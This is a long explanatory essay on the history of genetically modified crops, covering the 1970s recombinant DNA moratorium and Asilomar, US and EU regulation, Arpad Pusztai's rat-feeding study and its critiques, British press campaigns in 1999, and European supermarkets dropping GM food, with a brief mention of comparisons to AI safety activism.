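# The campaigns against genetically modified crops, the scientific consensus they opposed, and the comparison with AI safety activism

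## Genetically modified crops and their first rules, 1973 to 1996

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory, for example by adding a gene from another species. Farmers began planting them widely in 1996. By 2015 they covered 179.7 million hectares in 28 countries, more than a tenth of the world's arable land, according to *GM plants* (2016), a guide from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Very little of that land was in Europe, where campaigners had kept the crops out of most fields and supermarkets since the late 1990s. Critics of campaigns to slow artificial intelligence now liken them to the campaigns against GM food.

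The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that GM crops endanger human health or the environment (Royal Society 2016). The Royal Society, which launched its guide a week later, judged the GM food then available "at least as safe to eat" as other food, but acknowledged that new varieties could cross with related plants and cause unwanted environmental effects.

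### How a gene gets into a plant

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein. A plant cell has about 30,000 genes, and genetic modification typically adds one to ten more.

The usual carrier is *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that naturally transfers some of its DNA into plants, giving them tumours. Scientists first "disarm" it by cutting out most of the tumour-causing DNA, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Methods of Gene Transfer in Plants* explains. They leave the sequences at either end, which get whatever lies between them into the plant's genome. They put the gene they want into the gap, together with a marker gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, and then grow the bacteria alongside pieces of plant. Only some of the plant cells take up the new DNA, and a dose of the antibiotic kills the rest. A single plant cell can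 regrow into a whole plant, so scientists grow the survivors in tissue culture, and the resulting plants pass the new gene on to their seeds. The alternative is a "gene gun", which fires gold particles coated with DNA into plant cells.

Neither method lets the breeder choose where the gene lands. It often arrives in several copies, and its position affects both how strongly it works and how the plant's own genes behave. Breeders therefore cross the new plants back into established lines, discard the poor ones and test the rest outdoors for years. This randomness is the technical basis for the reasonable worry about unforeseen effects. The Royal Society answers that conventional breeding has the same problem, because viruses insert genes into plants and plant genomes are full of "jumping genes" that move about by themselves. The sweet potato has naturally carried *Agrobacterium* DNA for thousands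 of years. The Society found no evidence that GM varieties are more likely to have unforeseen effects than conventionally bred ones.

Breeders can only cross plants that are fairly closely related, but genetic modification can give a plant a gene from a bacterium. The technique only works if a few genes are enough to produce the trait and somebody already knows which ones. In the early years scientists knew few such genes, so the first big commercial traits were simple, and they were aimed at farmers.

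The first genetically modified trait to spread widely was herbicide tolerance, in soybeans that survive glyphosate, a weedkiller sold as Roundup. Glyphosate ordinarily kills the crop along with the weeds. With tolerant soybeans, farmers can spray the whole field while the crop is growing, instead of clearing weeds beforehand with several different chemicals. They can also sow into a weedy field and plough less, which reduces soil erosion. But they have to buy the herbicide that matches the seed, and the system does nothing to reduce farming's dependence on chemicals.

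Bt crops make an insect-killing protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which organic farmers already use as a spray. Because the plants protect themselves, farmers spray less insecticide. The Royal Society cites an estimate that Bt genes saved 450,000 tons of insecticide over twenty years, and describes the proteins as toxic to certain insects but harmless to beneficial insects and other animals.

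Shoppers could see or taste little benefit from either trait. In *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, a case study of how new food technologies gain or lose acceptance, Mohorčich (2018) gives this as one reason the crops later had so few defenders outside farming.

### The scientists' own pause

The scientists doing the work were the first to call for restraint. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from two viruses, one of them a monkey virus carrying tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him about the risk of such DNA getting into *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen put spliced genes from less alarming material into *E. coli*, and the genes worked there. Scientists at a conference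 that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg chaired the resulting committee.

Its open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile research.

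Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. *Time*'s *Doomsday* found a precedent in the physicists who kept atomic data from the Germans in 1939, though those physicists had asked their colleagues only to stop publishing.

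In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Most voted to go on under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. The lowest of four levels required lab coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Some experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers thought many of the hazards might turn out smaller than they feared, but warned that serious problems could arise later, when industry, medicine and agriculture took up the methods on a large scale.

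The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the principle into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments it required strains of *E. coli* so enfeebled that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Then it began to let go. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, sets out the steps:

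- In December 1978 the NIH issued looser rules, with a procedure for revising them further.
- In January 1980 it lowered containment for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether.

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, later co-wrote a proposal to make all the rules voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee considered this too drastic and voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions receiving NIH money.

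Meanwhile, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings on the experiments at the city's universities, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued for a full environmental review. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the research, but none passed.

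Biologists tend to remember all this as a success, and it was one in the narrow sense that three decades of such research produced no accidental epidemic. The scientists' motives were more mixed than the usual account suggests. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that the scientists at Asilomar accepted rules of their own because they feared harsher ones from Washington. Weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly taken out a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the exercise would have looked like a way to get rich quick. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, goes further and argues that scientific self-regulation won short-term acquiescence but led to what he calls "reactive distrust".

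The reassuring record was also limited as evidence about crops, because it came largely from weakened bacteria in closed laboratories. Crops grow outdoors, near their wild relatives, and people eat them.

### American rules for the product

Scientists had made the first GM plant, an antibiotic-resistant tobacco, by 1982. The Reagan administration set up a working group in 1984 to decide whether such products needed new laws, and the group concluded that they mostly did not. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided regulation among existing agencies according to a product's use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests.

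Product-based regulation scrutinizes a plant based on its traits and intended use, regardless of how the breeder made it. The American version was never entirely product-based. The Department of Agriculture required a permit before anyone released an engineered organism containing genetic material from a plant pest. Developers made many GM crops using *Agrobacterium*, which is a plant pest, so the method of manufacture brought those crops under review.

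The FDA's *Statement of Policy* of May 1992 set out how the agency would regulate food from genetically modified crops. It would judge a new food by its objective characteristics. The agency saw the new techniques as extensions of traditional breeding and knew of no evidence that foods made with them were, as a class, more dangerous than other foods. It therefore required no special label. It encouraged companies to consult it before selling a new variety but did not require them to. Producers remained legally responsible for the safety of what they sold, and the FDA could take unsafe food off the market.

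The policy went together with substantial equivalence, an idea that experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, were developing at the time. Under this idea, regulators can treat a new food as being as safe as its conventional counterpart if the two match in all respects that matter for safety and nutrition. If they differ, testing focuses on the differences.

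The FDA's own illustration was a tomato with an added peanut protein. Applied to that tomato, the agency's five points of comparison would go roughly like this:

1. **Toxicants.** Many food plants make natural poisons in small amounts. The developer checks that the new tomato contains no significantly higher levels than other edible tomatoes.
2. **Allergens.** The gene comes from a plant that many people are allergic to. Unless the developer can show that this particular protein does not set off reactions, the tomato must carry a warning, even if it looks and tastes the same as before.
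3. **Nutrients.** People eat tomatoes partly for their vitamins, so the developer measures whether those have changed.
4. **The new protein.** The developer assesses whether it is safe and nutritious in itself.
5. **Carbohydrates, fats and oils.** The developer did not set out to alter any, so there is little to examine here.

If a modified crop matches its conventional counterpart in everything except the new protein, the assessment can focus on that protein, which makes the method inexpensive and focused. But its reliability depends on what is measured, and under a voluntary system the company largely chose the tests. The FDA acknowledged that a changed nutrient level or a raised toxicant might go unnoticed without a specific test.

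### European rules for the process

European governments instead regulated GM crops according to the technique used to make them. In April 1990 the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), a law on releasing GM organisms into the environment. Anyone who wanted to plant a GM crop, for research or for sale, had to submit a risk assessment and wait for official consent. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), likewise defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally.

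Herbicide tolerance shows the difference most clearly, because breeders can also produce it without genetic modification. Under process-based regulation, a tolerant crop needs consent as a GM organism if it was genetically modified but not if it was conventionally bred, even though farmers may spray the same chemical on both with the same effect on the weeds. Caradus, who works for a plant-technology company in New Zealand, objects in *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* (2023) that regulators treat some techniques as riskier even when the end products are practically identical. The best reply is that the method does carry some information. Genetic modification can in theory put almost any known gene into almost any plant, as the FDA itself observed, and it is reasonable to look first at a technique with that much reach and a short track record. It is harder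 to say how long that will stay reasonable as the track record grows.

The Council of the European Communities based the 1990 directive on the idea that environmental policy should be preventive. Prevention, strictly speaking, deals with known hazards. The precautionary principle extends the idea to suspected ones, though people use that term for two quite different rules.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. Governments endorsed a rule of this kind at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. If early evidence suggested that a new crop's pollen harmed butterflies, for example, a regulator could require buffer strips or further monitoring before the harm was proven. The weak version does not require a ban, and most people would readily apply it to a new drug.

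The strong version requires a developer to show that a crop is safe before anyone plants it. Its effect depends on how much proof is enough. If the rule were taken literally, no crop could pass, including conventional ones, because no experiment can rule out every harm. American law already contained a workable form of the rule for food additives, whose makers had to show "a reasonable certainty" of no harm. In 1992 the FDA presumed that most substances added to food by genetic modification would be exempt from that requirement because they closely resembled what people already ate.

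### The first products on the shelves

The first GM food on sale was the Flavr Savr tomato, which the Californian company Calgene launched in May 1994. An added gene kept it firm for longer. Calgene advertised that the tomato was genetically engineered, using labels on the wrapping, leaflets in shops and a telephone number for questions, and people bought it. But the company lost money because its staff were geneticists with no experience of shipping fruit, and they packed some lorries so badly that the tomatoes had to be shovelled out.

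In Britain, cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast went on sale in the early 1990s as "vegetarian cheese", and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996. Some campaign groups objected, but shoppers on the whole took to both products, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the UK Parliament's science office. Neither product attracted sustained criticism in the British press, whose coverage of biotechnology from 1973 to 1996 had been generally favourable.

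Businesses were already more nervous than their customers. Chinese farmers had planted the first commercial GM crop, a virus-resistant tobacco, in 1992, but China withdrew it between 1995 and 1997 after cigarette makers worried that smokers might refuse it. Many people in Europe also opposed GM food, though the press was quiet. In the 1996 survey figures that Mohorčich reproduces, opposition was 22% in the Netherlands, 33% in Britain, 57% in Denmark and 69% in Austria, before most people in those countries could have eaten any.

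## The Pusztai experiment and the British press in 1998 and 1999

In March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, Britain's health minister, announced that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. The most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. In their study of the press for Parliament, Durant and Lindsey treat the announcement as one of two events in 1996 that changed how the British saw GM food. The other came in the autumn, when American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and conventional crops mixed together.

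Until then, shoppers who disliked GM food could avoid buying the labelled tins of tomato paste. But soya goes into many processed foods, and shoppers could no longer tell which of them contained GM soya. Officials said there was no evidence of harm, as they had once said about beef. BSE, a cattle disease, has no bearing on whether GM soya is safe to eat, but it was a fair reason to trust official reassurances less.

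Opposition grew slowly at first. In June 1998 the Prince of Wales called for a public debate on growing GM crops in Britain, and in July English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, called for a three-year moratorium on planting them commercially. Howarth (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Discursive intersections of newspapers and policy elites*, identifies the interventions of the prince and of Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Aberdeen, as the two that turned scattered and ambivalent newspaper coverage into a fight.

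### The rats and the potatoes

Arpad Pusztai worked at the Rowett Research Institute, a nutrition laboratory, and was a leading expert on lectins, plant proteins that bind to sugars. Many lectins protect the plant by damaging the guts of insects. Some damage human guts too, which is why cooks soak and boil red kidney beans. Plant scientists wanted to put lectin genes into crops as a built-in insecticide, and in 1995 the Scottish Office funded a three-year project to find genes that would harm pests but not people. Pusztai beat 28 other bidders to run the project, according to Bell's *GM foods turn political hot potato*, a sympathetic account for the campaign group GRAIN.

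Most details of the experiment come from evidence that Pusztai, his colleague Stanley Ewen and the Rowett's managers gave to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (1999). Pusztai chose a lectin from snowdrop bulbs, known as GNA, because six years of feeding it to rats had convinced him that it was harmless, even at much higher doses than a GM plant would produce. His partners put the GNA gene into potatoes and produced two GM lines. The purpose was to work out how regulators should test such crops, and nobody intended to sell the potatoes.

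The main comparison was between three diets:

- GM potatoes that made the snowdrop lectin.
- Ordinary potatoes of the parent variety.
- Ordinary potatoes with snowdrop lectin mixed in.

If the rats on the first and third diets both changed, the lectin was probably responsible. If only the rats on GM potatoes changed, the cause had to be something else about those potatoes, such as the other DNA inserted with the gene. That result would have been far more important, because other GM crops contained similar DNA.

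Each group had six rats, and a complete experiment, including controls, used 50 to 55. The team ran three trials of 10 days and one of 110 days, weighed the rats' organs and tested how strongly their white blood cells responded to a stimulus. In the 10-day trials, Pusztai found differences in the weight of some organs and a weaker white blood cell response in rats fed GM potatoes. The immune difference did not appear in the 110-day trial. Pusztai attributed this to natural potato toxins, which he said had by then suppressed the response in all the rats that ate potatoes, GM or not.

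### Two and a half minutes of television

On 10 August 1998 the ITV programme *World in Action* showed about 150 seconds of an interview with Pusztai, recorded seven weeks earlier. He talked about slight growth retardation and effects on the immune system, and said he would not eat GM potatoes himself. He also called it "very, very unfair to use our fellow citizens as guinea-pigs". No journal had reviewed or published the work. When MPs later asked him for the evidence behind the guinea-pig remark, he said that only one peer-reviewed feeding study of a GM food existed. That is a good argument for more testing, but it isn't evidence that anyone had been harmed. The remark about growth was also poorly supported. In the long trial the rats on GM potatoes had grown about as well as the others, though only because the staff gave them extra protein.

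The Rowett then put out a press release about potatoes with a gene for a different lectin, concanavalin A, which comes from the jack bean and strongly stimulates the immune system. Nobody had done a feeding experiment with such potatoes. Rats had eaten ordinary potatoes with concanavalin A mixed in, and somebody had confused the two. Philip James, the institute's director, told the Science and Technology Committee that Pusztai had rewritten part of the draft release. Pusztai said he did not see the release until four days later and had never discussed such an experiment with the press. One MP looked through the transcript of the programme and found no mention of concanavalin A.

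James suspended Pusztai from his lectin work on 12 August, took away his data, forbade him to discuss unpublished results and ordered an audit. Pusztai said the audit took less than ten hours. *The strange case of the rats* (Arthur, 1999), in *The Independent*, reported that the auditors cleared him of fraud but found that his data did not support his claims. Pusztai was 68 and had been working on annual contracts since reaching retirement age, and James let the last one lapse at the end of the year. Newspapers wrote that the institute had sacked Pusztai. James denied this, and also denied that anyone in government or industry had put pressure on him.

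The Rowett handled this badly. It praised Pusztai, described an experiment that did not exist, and then silenced him within three days, which looked very much like a cover-up to people who already distrusted official science. But the institute's conduct is not evidence of how the potatoes affected the rats.

### The Royal Society's objections

In April 1999 the Royal Society set up a working group, which sent the available reports to six anonymous reviewers with expertise in fields such as statistics, nutrition and immunology. The society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) called the work "flawed in many aspects of design, execution and analysis" and made five main objections.

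The GM potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than the unmodified ones. Pusztai never disputed this and regarded it as a finding, since it meant that the potatoes were not "substantially equivalent" to their parents. But it ruined the comparison, because a young rat that gets too little protein will grow less and may have smaller organs, whatever the cause of the shortage. The new gene may not have caused the difference in protein, since plants regrown from cells in tissue culture often vary, and Pusztai himself listed this as a possible cause. The reviewers wanted the diets fully analysed and the trial repeated with several separate GM strains, so that the effect of the gene could be distinguished from ordinary differences between potato lines.

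The team's attempt to fix the first problem created a second. Home Office rules on animal welfare did not allow them to starve the rats, so in the long trial they added protein to the GM diet. Any difference between the groups might then have come from an inadequate or incomplete supplement. All the diets were unusual for rats in any case.

The groups were also small. With six rats to a diet, one or two unusual animals can shift an average a long way, and the team compared many organs across several diets, so some differences were bound to appear by chance. In what is probably his best argument, Pusztai told the MPs that chance would have produced about six statistically significant differences, but he had found 50. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, six false positives would mean roughly 120 comparisons, so 50 does look like a lot.

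The significant results are weaker evidence than they seem because the comparisons were not independent. As the Royal Society pointed out, underfeeding affects many organs at once, so a single poorly fed group can produce dozens of "significant" results. Even if the groups did differ, that would not show that genetic modification was the cause. Graham Horgan, a statistician whose analysis Pusztai submitted to the MPs to support his case, found no consistent pattern in the organ weights across the four experiments. Pusztai replied that the trials had used two different GM lines and different amounts of protein, so there was no reason to expect them to match. That may be true, but then each result rests on a single small trial.

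The reviewers' fourth objection was that, as far as they could tell, the measurements were not blinded, so the people taking them knew which rats had eaten which potatoes. This matters most for judgements made under a microscope, where a scientist who expects a longer or thicker structure can easily find one without meaning to cheat.

Finally, the reviewers found that the team had used the wrong statistical tests. To show that genetic modification itself had harmed the immune system, Pusztai needed a clear difference between rats fed GM potatoes and rats fed ordinary potatoes with added lectin. The reviewers found no interpretable differences in the appropriate comparisons.

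The Society found no reliable evidence that the potatoes were harmful, but said this did not rule out harm, and described the larger and better controlled study that would be needed. The government's toxicity committee, COT (1999), similarly decided that the studies could not by themselves establish how the potatoes affected rats. Most of the newspapers missed the Society's further point that even a perfect experiment would have provided evidence about one gene in one potato, and very little about GM food in general.

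Pusztai's supporters questioned whether the Society was impartial. GMWatch, a campaign group, points out that two members of the working group, William Hill and Brian Heap, had earlier signed a letter backing the Society's president after he warned against releasing unsubstantiated research. The complaint has some merit, and the Society would have done better to choose other people. But Pusztai and Ewen had themselves told Parliament about the difference in protein between the potatoes, the protein added to the diets and the groups of only six rats, so the main objections to the experiment do not depend on trusting the Society.

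### The scientists who backed him

On 12 February 1999 a group of scientists published a memorandum in Pusztai's defence. Connor (1999), in *The Independent* article *GM food harmed rats, says research*, counted 20 scientists, Greenpeace (1999) counted 22, and Durant and Lindsey use both figures. The text reproduced in urban75's *Genetics update* (1999) accounts for both, since it lists 20 scientists who had reviewed the data and agreed with the memorandum, followed by two others who signed it. A later copy, Vivat Academia's *Memorandum* (1999), lists one more reviewer, and Pusztai told the MPs that there were 24. The right number for February 1999 is therefore 22, although strictly only two people signed.

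The memorandum describes the reviewers as independent, but one of them, Ewen, had worked with Pusztai for more than a decade and had examined the rats' guts for this project. Pusztai had sent his report to about 30 scientists who asked for it, on condition that they evaluate it. The reviewers were qualified, but they were not the cross-section of experts that journal referees are supposed to be.

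They argued that the data showed significant differences in organ weight and immune response, that the results were good enough for scientific papers, and that the Rowett had treated Pusztai harshly and secretively. They accepted that some of the findings were preliminary and asked for more research. Later reviews went against them on the science, but they had a stronger case about secrecy. British regulators relied largely on unpublished safety data from companies, and one MP complained that the public could hardly judge the safety of GM food if nobody published the evidence.

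James and his colleague Andrew Chesson agreed with a good deal of this. They told the Science and Technology Committee that American testing methods were too weak for the crops then in development. For example, companies often tested a protein made by bacteria instead of the same protein made by the plant, although the two can differ. Yet neither man was worried about the few GM foods already on sale in Britain. James, Burke and Pennington (1999), in *'Frankenstein' foods*, went further and described those foods as completely safe. Pusztai and James therefore disagreed less than the newspapers suggested. Both wanted better tests but differed over whether this experiment had found anything.

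### The Lancet paper

Part of the work first appeared in a journal in October 1999, when *The Lancet* published *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* (Ewen and Pusztai, 1999). The paper covered only the digestive tract, in rats that had eaten the potatoes for 10 days. It reported various changes, including growth of the stomach lining, and suggested that the DNA used to insert the gene might have caused some of them, in which case other GM plants might cause them too.

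*The Lancet*'s referees were split, and two of them criticised the paper publicly, according to Times Higher Education's *GM hot potato is a burning issue* (1999). Richard Horton, the editor, defended his decision by saying that after BSE the public no longer accepted scientists' reassurances and wanted a more open debate, the BBC (1999) reported. He added that publication was not a "vindication" of the authors, according to a press report reposted by IATP, an American farm-policy institute. He also printed a sharp critique by Dutch scientists in the same issue. The Royal Society's president, Aaron Klug, said the Society would not have published the paper, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. *The Lancet* had already called the Society "breathtakingly arrogant", as The Independent (1999) recalled.

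Horton had a point, because much of the public argument was about data that few people had seen, and publication let outsiders check it. But many readers take publication in *The Lancet* as a sign of a paper's quality, whatever the editor writes alongside it.

The paper did not resolve the experiment's problems. It argued that if the lectin did not explain a change in the gut, something about genetic modification probably did. Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, objects that the researchers settled on this explanation without looking for others. The inference requires the GM potatoes and the lectin-spiked potatoes to have been otherwise alike, and they were not.

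### "Frankenfood"

Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times* in June 1992, shortly after the FDA announced its relaxed policy on GM food. He joked that if scientists wanted to sell it, perhaps it was time for the villagers to light their torches and march on the castle.

British newspapers mostly used the phrase "Frankenstein food", and they used it very often in February 1999. The *Daily Mail* used it when it launched its campaign on 6 February, and four days later took credit for getting the supermarket chain Sainsbury's to label "Frankenstein food". After Tony Blair, the prime minister, said he was happy to eat GM food, the *Mirror* put him on its front page as "The Prime Monster". Even the *Daily Telegraph*, which did not campaign, used the phrase in headlines, though it put "Frankenstein" in quotation marks.

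The word implied that GM food was unnatural, because its makers had joined parts that belonged in different bodies, and that they would lose control of it. It also cast the scientists as arrogant and the angry villagers as sensible. A toxicologist could not test any of this. The word also applied equally to an experimental potato that nobody meant to sell and to the soya already in people's bread. This was very useful to campaigners, because doubts about one GM plant became doubts about all of them.

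### How the newspapers covered the dispute

Durant and Lindsey collected coverage from eleven national newspapers between 8 January and 8 June 1999. They coded 1,854 articles by format, subject, type of author and other features. About 330 of these dealt with other biotechnology and did not mention GM food. They also monitored four BBC programmes, but these gave too few items to count. They divided the dispute into six phases, the last of which began as their sample ended. The table lists the first five, with the share of news articles written by political and science journalists.

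| Phase | Dates in 1999 | Main events | Political journalists | Science journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude | To 31 January | 100 chefs and food writers campaign for a ban | 41% | 5% |
| Gathering storm | 1–10 February | Conservatives demand a moratorium; two papers launch campaigns | 40% | 0% |
| Storm breaks | 11–12 February | Scientists publish the memorandum backing Pusztai | 45% | 0% |
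| Storm | 13–20 February | GM food on the front pages every day | 38% | 10% |
| Heavy rain | 21 February–8 June | Coverage falls but stays well above 1998 levels | 32% | 13% |

Science correspondents wrote at most 15% of the news in any phase, and none on the two days when the story broke. They wrote 18% of feature articles, slightly more than any other group. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media*, a summary of the study, records that a House of Lords committee saw the use of non-specialist journalists as one of the main problems. The committee's view is plausible but unproven, because the study did not measure whether science correspondents made fewer mistakes. Much of the story was also political, since Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, had financial links to biotechnology and there were decisions to make about labelling.

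Some of the mistakes were serious. The *Mirror* reported that GM potatoes had shrunk rats' organs, including their brains, and that similar effects in people could mean more cancer and more deaths in flu epidemics. *The Guardian* reported that Lord Sainsbury had owned the company that controlled the patent on a piece of DNA used in Pusztai's potatoes. The patent belonged to Monsanto, the American seed and chemical company, and the paper's editor had to apologise the next day. On BBC radio, John Humphrys said that a group of the world's most respected scientists had demanded a moratorium on GM food. The scientists' memorandum did not demand one, although Vyvyan Howard, one of the scientists on its list, called for one on the same programme. Downing Street complained after Humphrys interviewed a cabinet minister that morning, but the BBC's appeals committee sided with Humphrys.

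The study's main finding is that coverage differed more between newspapers that campaigned and those that did not than between tabloids and broadsheets. Eight of the eleven papers campaigned. Three did so openly. The *Daily Mail* wanted a moratorium, the *Independent on Sunday* a three-year freeze and the *Mirror* labels on all GM food. The other five, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, never declared a campaign but wrote in a similar style. *The Times*, *The Sunday Times* and the *Daily Telegraph* stuck to ordinary reporting. Before February, about a third of the campaigning papers' articles were commentary, while the other three papers printed none. Durant and Lindsey conclude that the campaigning papers set the agenda.

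They probably did, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers identified undeclared campaigns partly by their emotive language and sensational headlines, so the finding that campaigning papers had more sensational headlines is partly circular. The gap in commentary was also modest. Over the whole five months, opinion pieces made up 27% of the campaigning papers' articles on GM food and 22% of the others'. The count left out *The Express*, which the researchers ranked among the fiercest campaigners, and *The Sun*, the country's best-selling daily. The campaigning papers also printed the other side at times. At the height of the row, *The Independent* ran a very critical review of Pusztai's work by Tom Sanders, a professor of nutrition.

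BSE came up in 25% of the articles on GM food in January, 15% in early February and 13% over the whole period. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that the BSE crisis helped cause the GM dispute. It shows that journalists had BSE in mind before coverage surged. But the coders recorded only whether an article mentioned the disease, so a minister's denial that GM food was like BSE would have counted the same as a warning that it was.

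Content analysis, the method of sorting and counting what the media publish, can show how much appeared, when, in which papers and under whose name, but not what readers believed or whether an article changed their minds. Opinion in Britain seems to have moved from cautious approval in 1996 to sceptical disapproval by late 1999. *Daily Mail* readers may have turned against GM food because of the *Mail*, or the *Mail* may have campaigned because its readers had already turned. It was competing with *The Express* for circulation, so it had a strong incentive to judge its readers' views correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have had to question the same people before and after February 1999 and compare readers of different papers. Durant and Lindsey think that the press and the public influenced each other, and that, given public feeling at the time, some other event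 could have started the controversy just as well as the memorandum.

The government treated the newspapers as a guide to what voters thought. Blair first tried to fight them, complaining in the *Daily Telegraph* of two weeks of misinformation. Howarth argues that this only gave the campaigns more momentum, partly because the papers' position was hard to refute. They mostly claimed that nobody knew whether GM food was safe, rather than that it was dangerous, and that people should not have to eat it in the meantime. Blair later conceded that the science was uncertain.

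## How Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops, 1996 to 2015

In April 1996 the European Union (EU) allowed Monsanto to sell its genetically modified (GM) herbicide-tolerant soybeans without requiring a label. When the first mixed shipments of GM and ordinary soybeans arrived that autumn, Greenpeace activists in rubber dinghies delayed some of them at several ports, and the French newspaper *Libération* ran the headline "Alerte au Soja Fou" ("mad soya alert"). *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow 2009) describes the shipments as an ideal target for opponents, who could accuse companies and governments of force-feeding people GM food. Within three years the EU had stopped approving new GM crops.

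### A late and mixed coalition

The groups that later led the campaign were slow to join it. In 1986 Benedikt Haerlin, then a German Green member of the European Parliament, happened to meet Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist who had been warning about genetic engineering for ten years with little success. Haerlin founded a small information network and later ran Greenpeace's international campaign against GM food. But Stecklow (1999) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that as late as 1995 some of Haerlin's colleagues thought they had lost, because the first products were on their way. Friends of the Earth was busy with rainforests, climate change and roads. Greenpeace's leaders also doubted that such a technical subject would interest the public, and expected biotechnology to bring some environmental benefits, according to Tiberghien and Papic (2006) in *Crisis of Democratic Governance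 and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*. The success of the November 1996 protests surprised them.

Greenpeace International budgeted only $250,000 for the campaign in 1999 and had about 15 people working on it full time. The campaign's strength came from the range of its allies. King, a former molecular biologist who helped found the British campaign, recalls in *The anti-GM food campaign celebrates 20 years of success* that its allies in Britain ranged from the Consumers' Association and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds to Earth First! anarchists.

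These allies wanted different things. Most consumer groups wanted stricter tests and labels, but did not oppose GM crops as such. The Soil Association, which represents British organic farming, feared that the crops would pass new traits to wild plants and soil bacteria. The Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, objected to depending on multinational seed companies. They could all support labelling, because consumer groups thought it would give shoppers a choice and Greenpeace thought it would drive the products off the shelves. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, still lists GM labelling among its successes.

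The campaigns also benefited the groups that ran them. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) argues that the issue rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble and gave small groups an audience, which encouraged them to continue. Industry had a much larger financial stake, and neither side's interests determine who was right.

### Why the supermarkets gave way first

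In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland promised that all its own-label food would be free of GM ingredients from May (Farmers Weekly, 1998, *Iceland pledge GM-free food*). Many in the industry said nobody could guarantee this for imported soya, but Malcolm Walker, who ran Iceland and belonged to Greenpeace, had found suppliers, mostly American, who would keep conventional soya separate from GM soya. According to Farmers Weekly, Iceland's technical manager later complained to MPs that government officials had told the company it would not find any such suppliers.

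Iceland's GM ban came before most of its customers were concerned about GM food. Patrick Holden, the Soil Association's director, told Stecklow that in early 1998 most British consumers had only a "vague idea" of what it was. The newspaper campaigns began almost a year later. In *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns*, Walker (2019) says the policy raised sales but denies that this was the motive. The Irish Times, in *Britain's green grocer started out on a Welsh roadside*, reported that Iceland's pre-tax profits rose from £50 million to £65 million after the ban. That figure covers the whole business, so it is weak evidence of the ban's effect.

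The other chains soon followed. In spring 1999 Tesco, Britain's biggest supermarket chain, and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, announced they were dropping GM ingredients, hours after a cabinet minister had defended them. The Independent reported that Tesco was working with Greenpeace on the change. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) suggests that the chains acted mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they doubted the food's safety.

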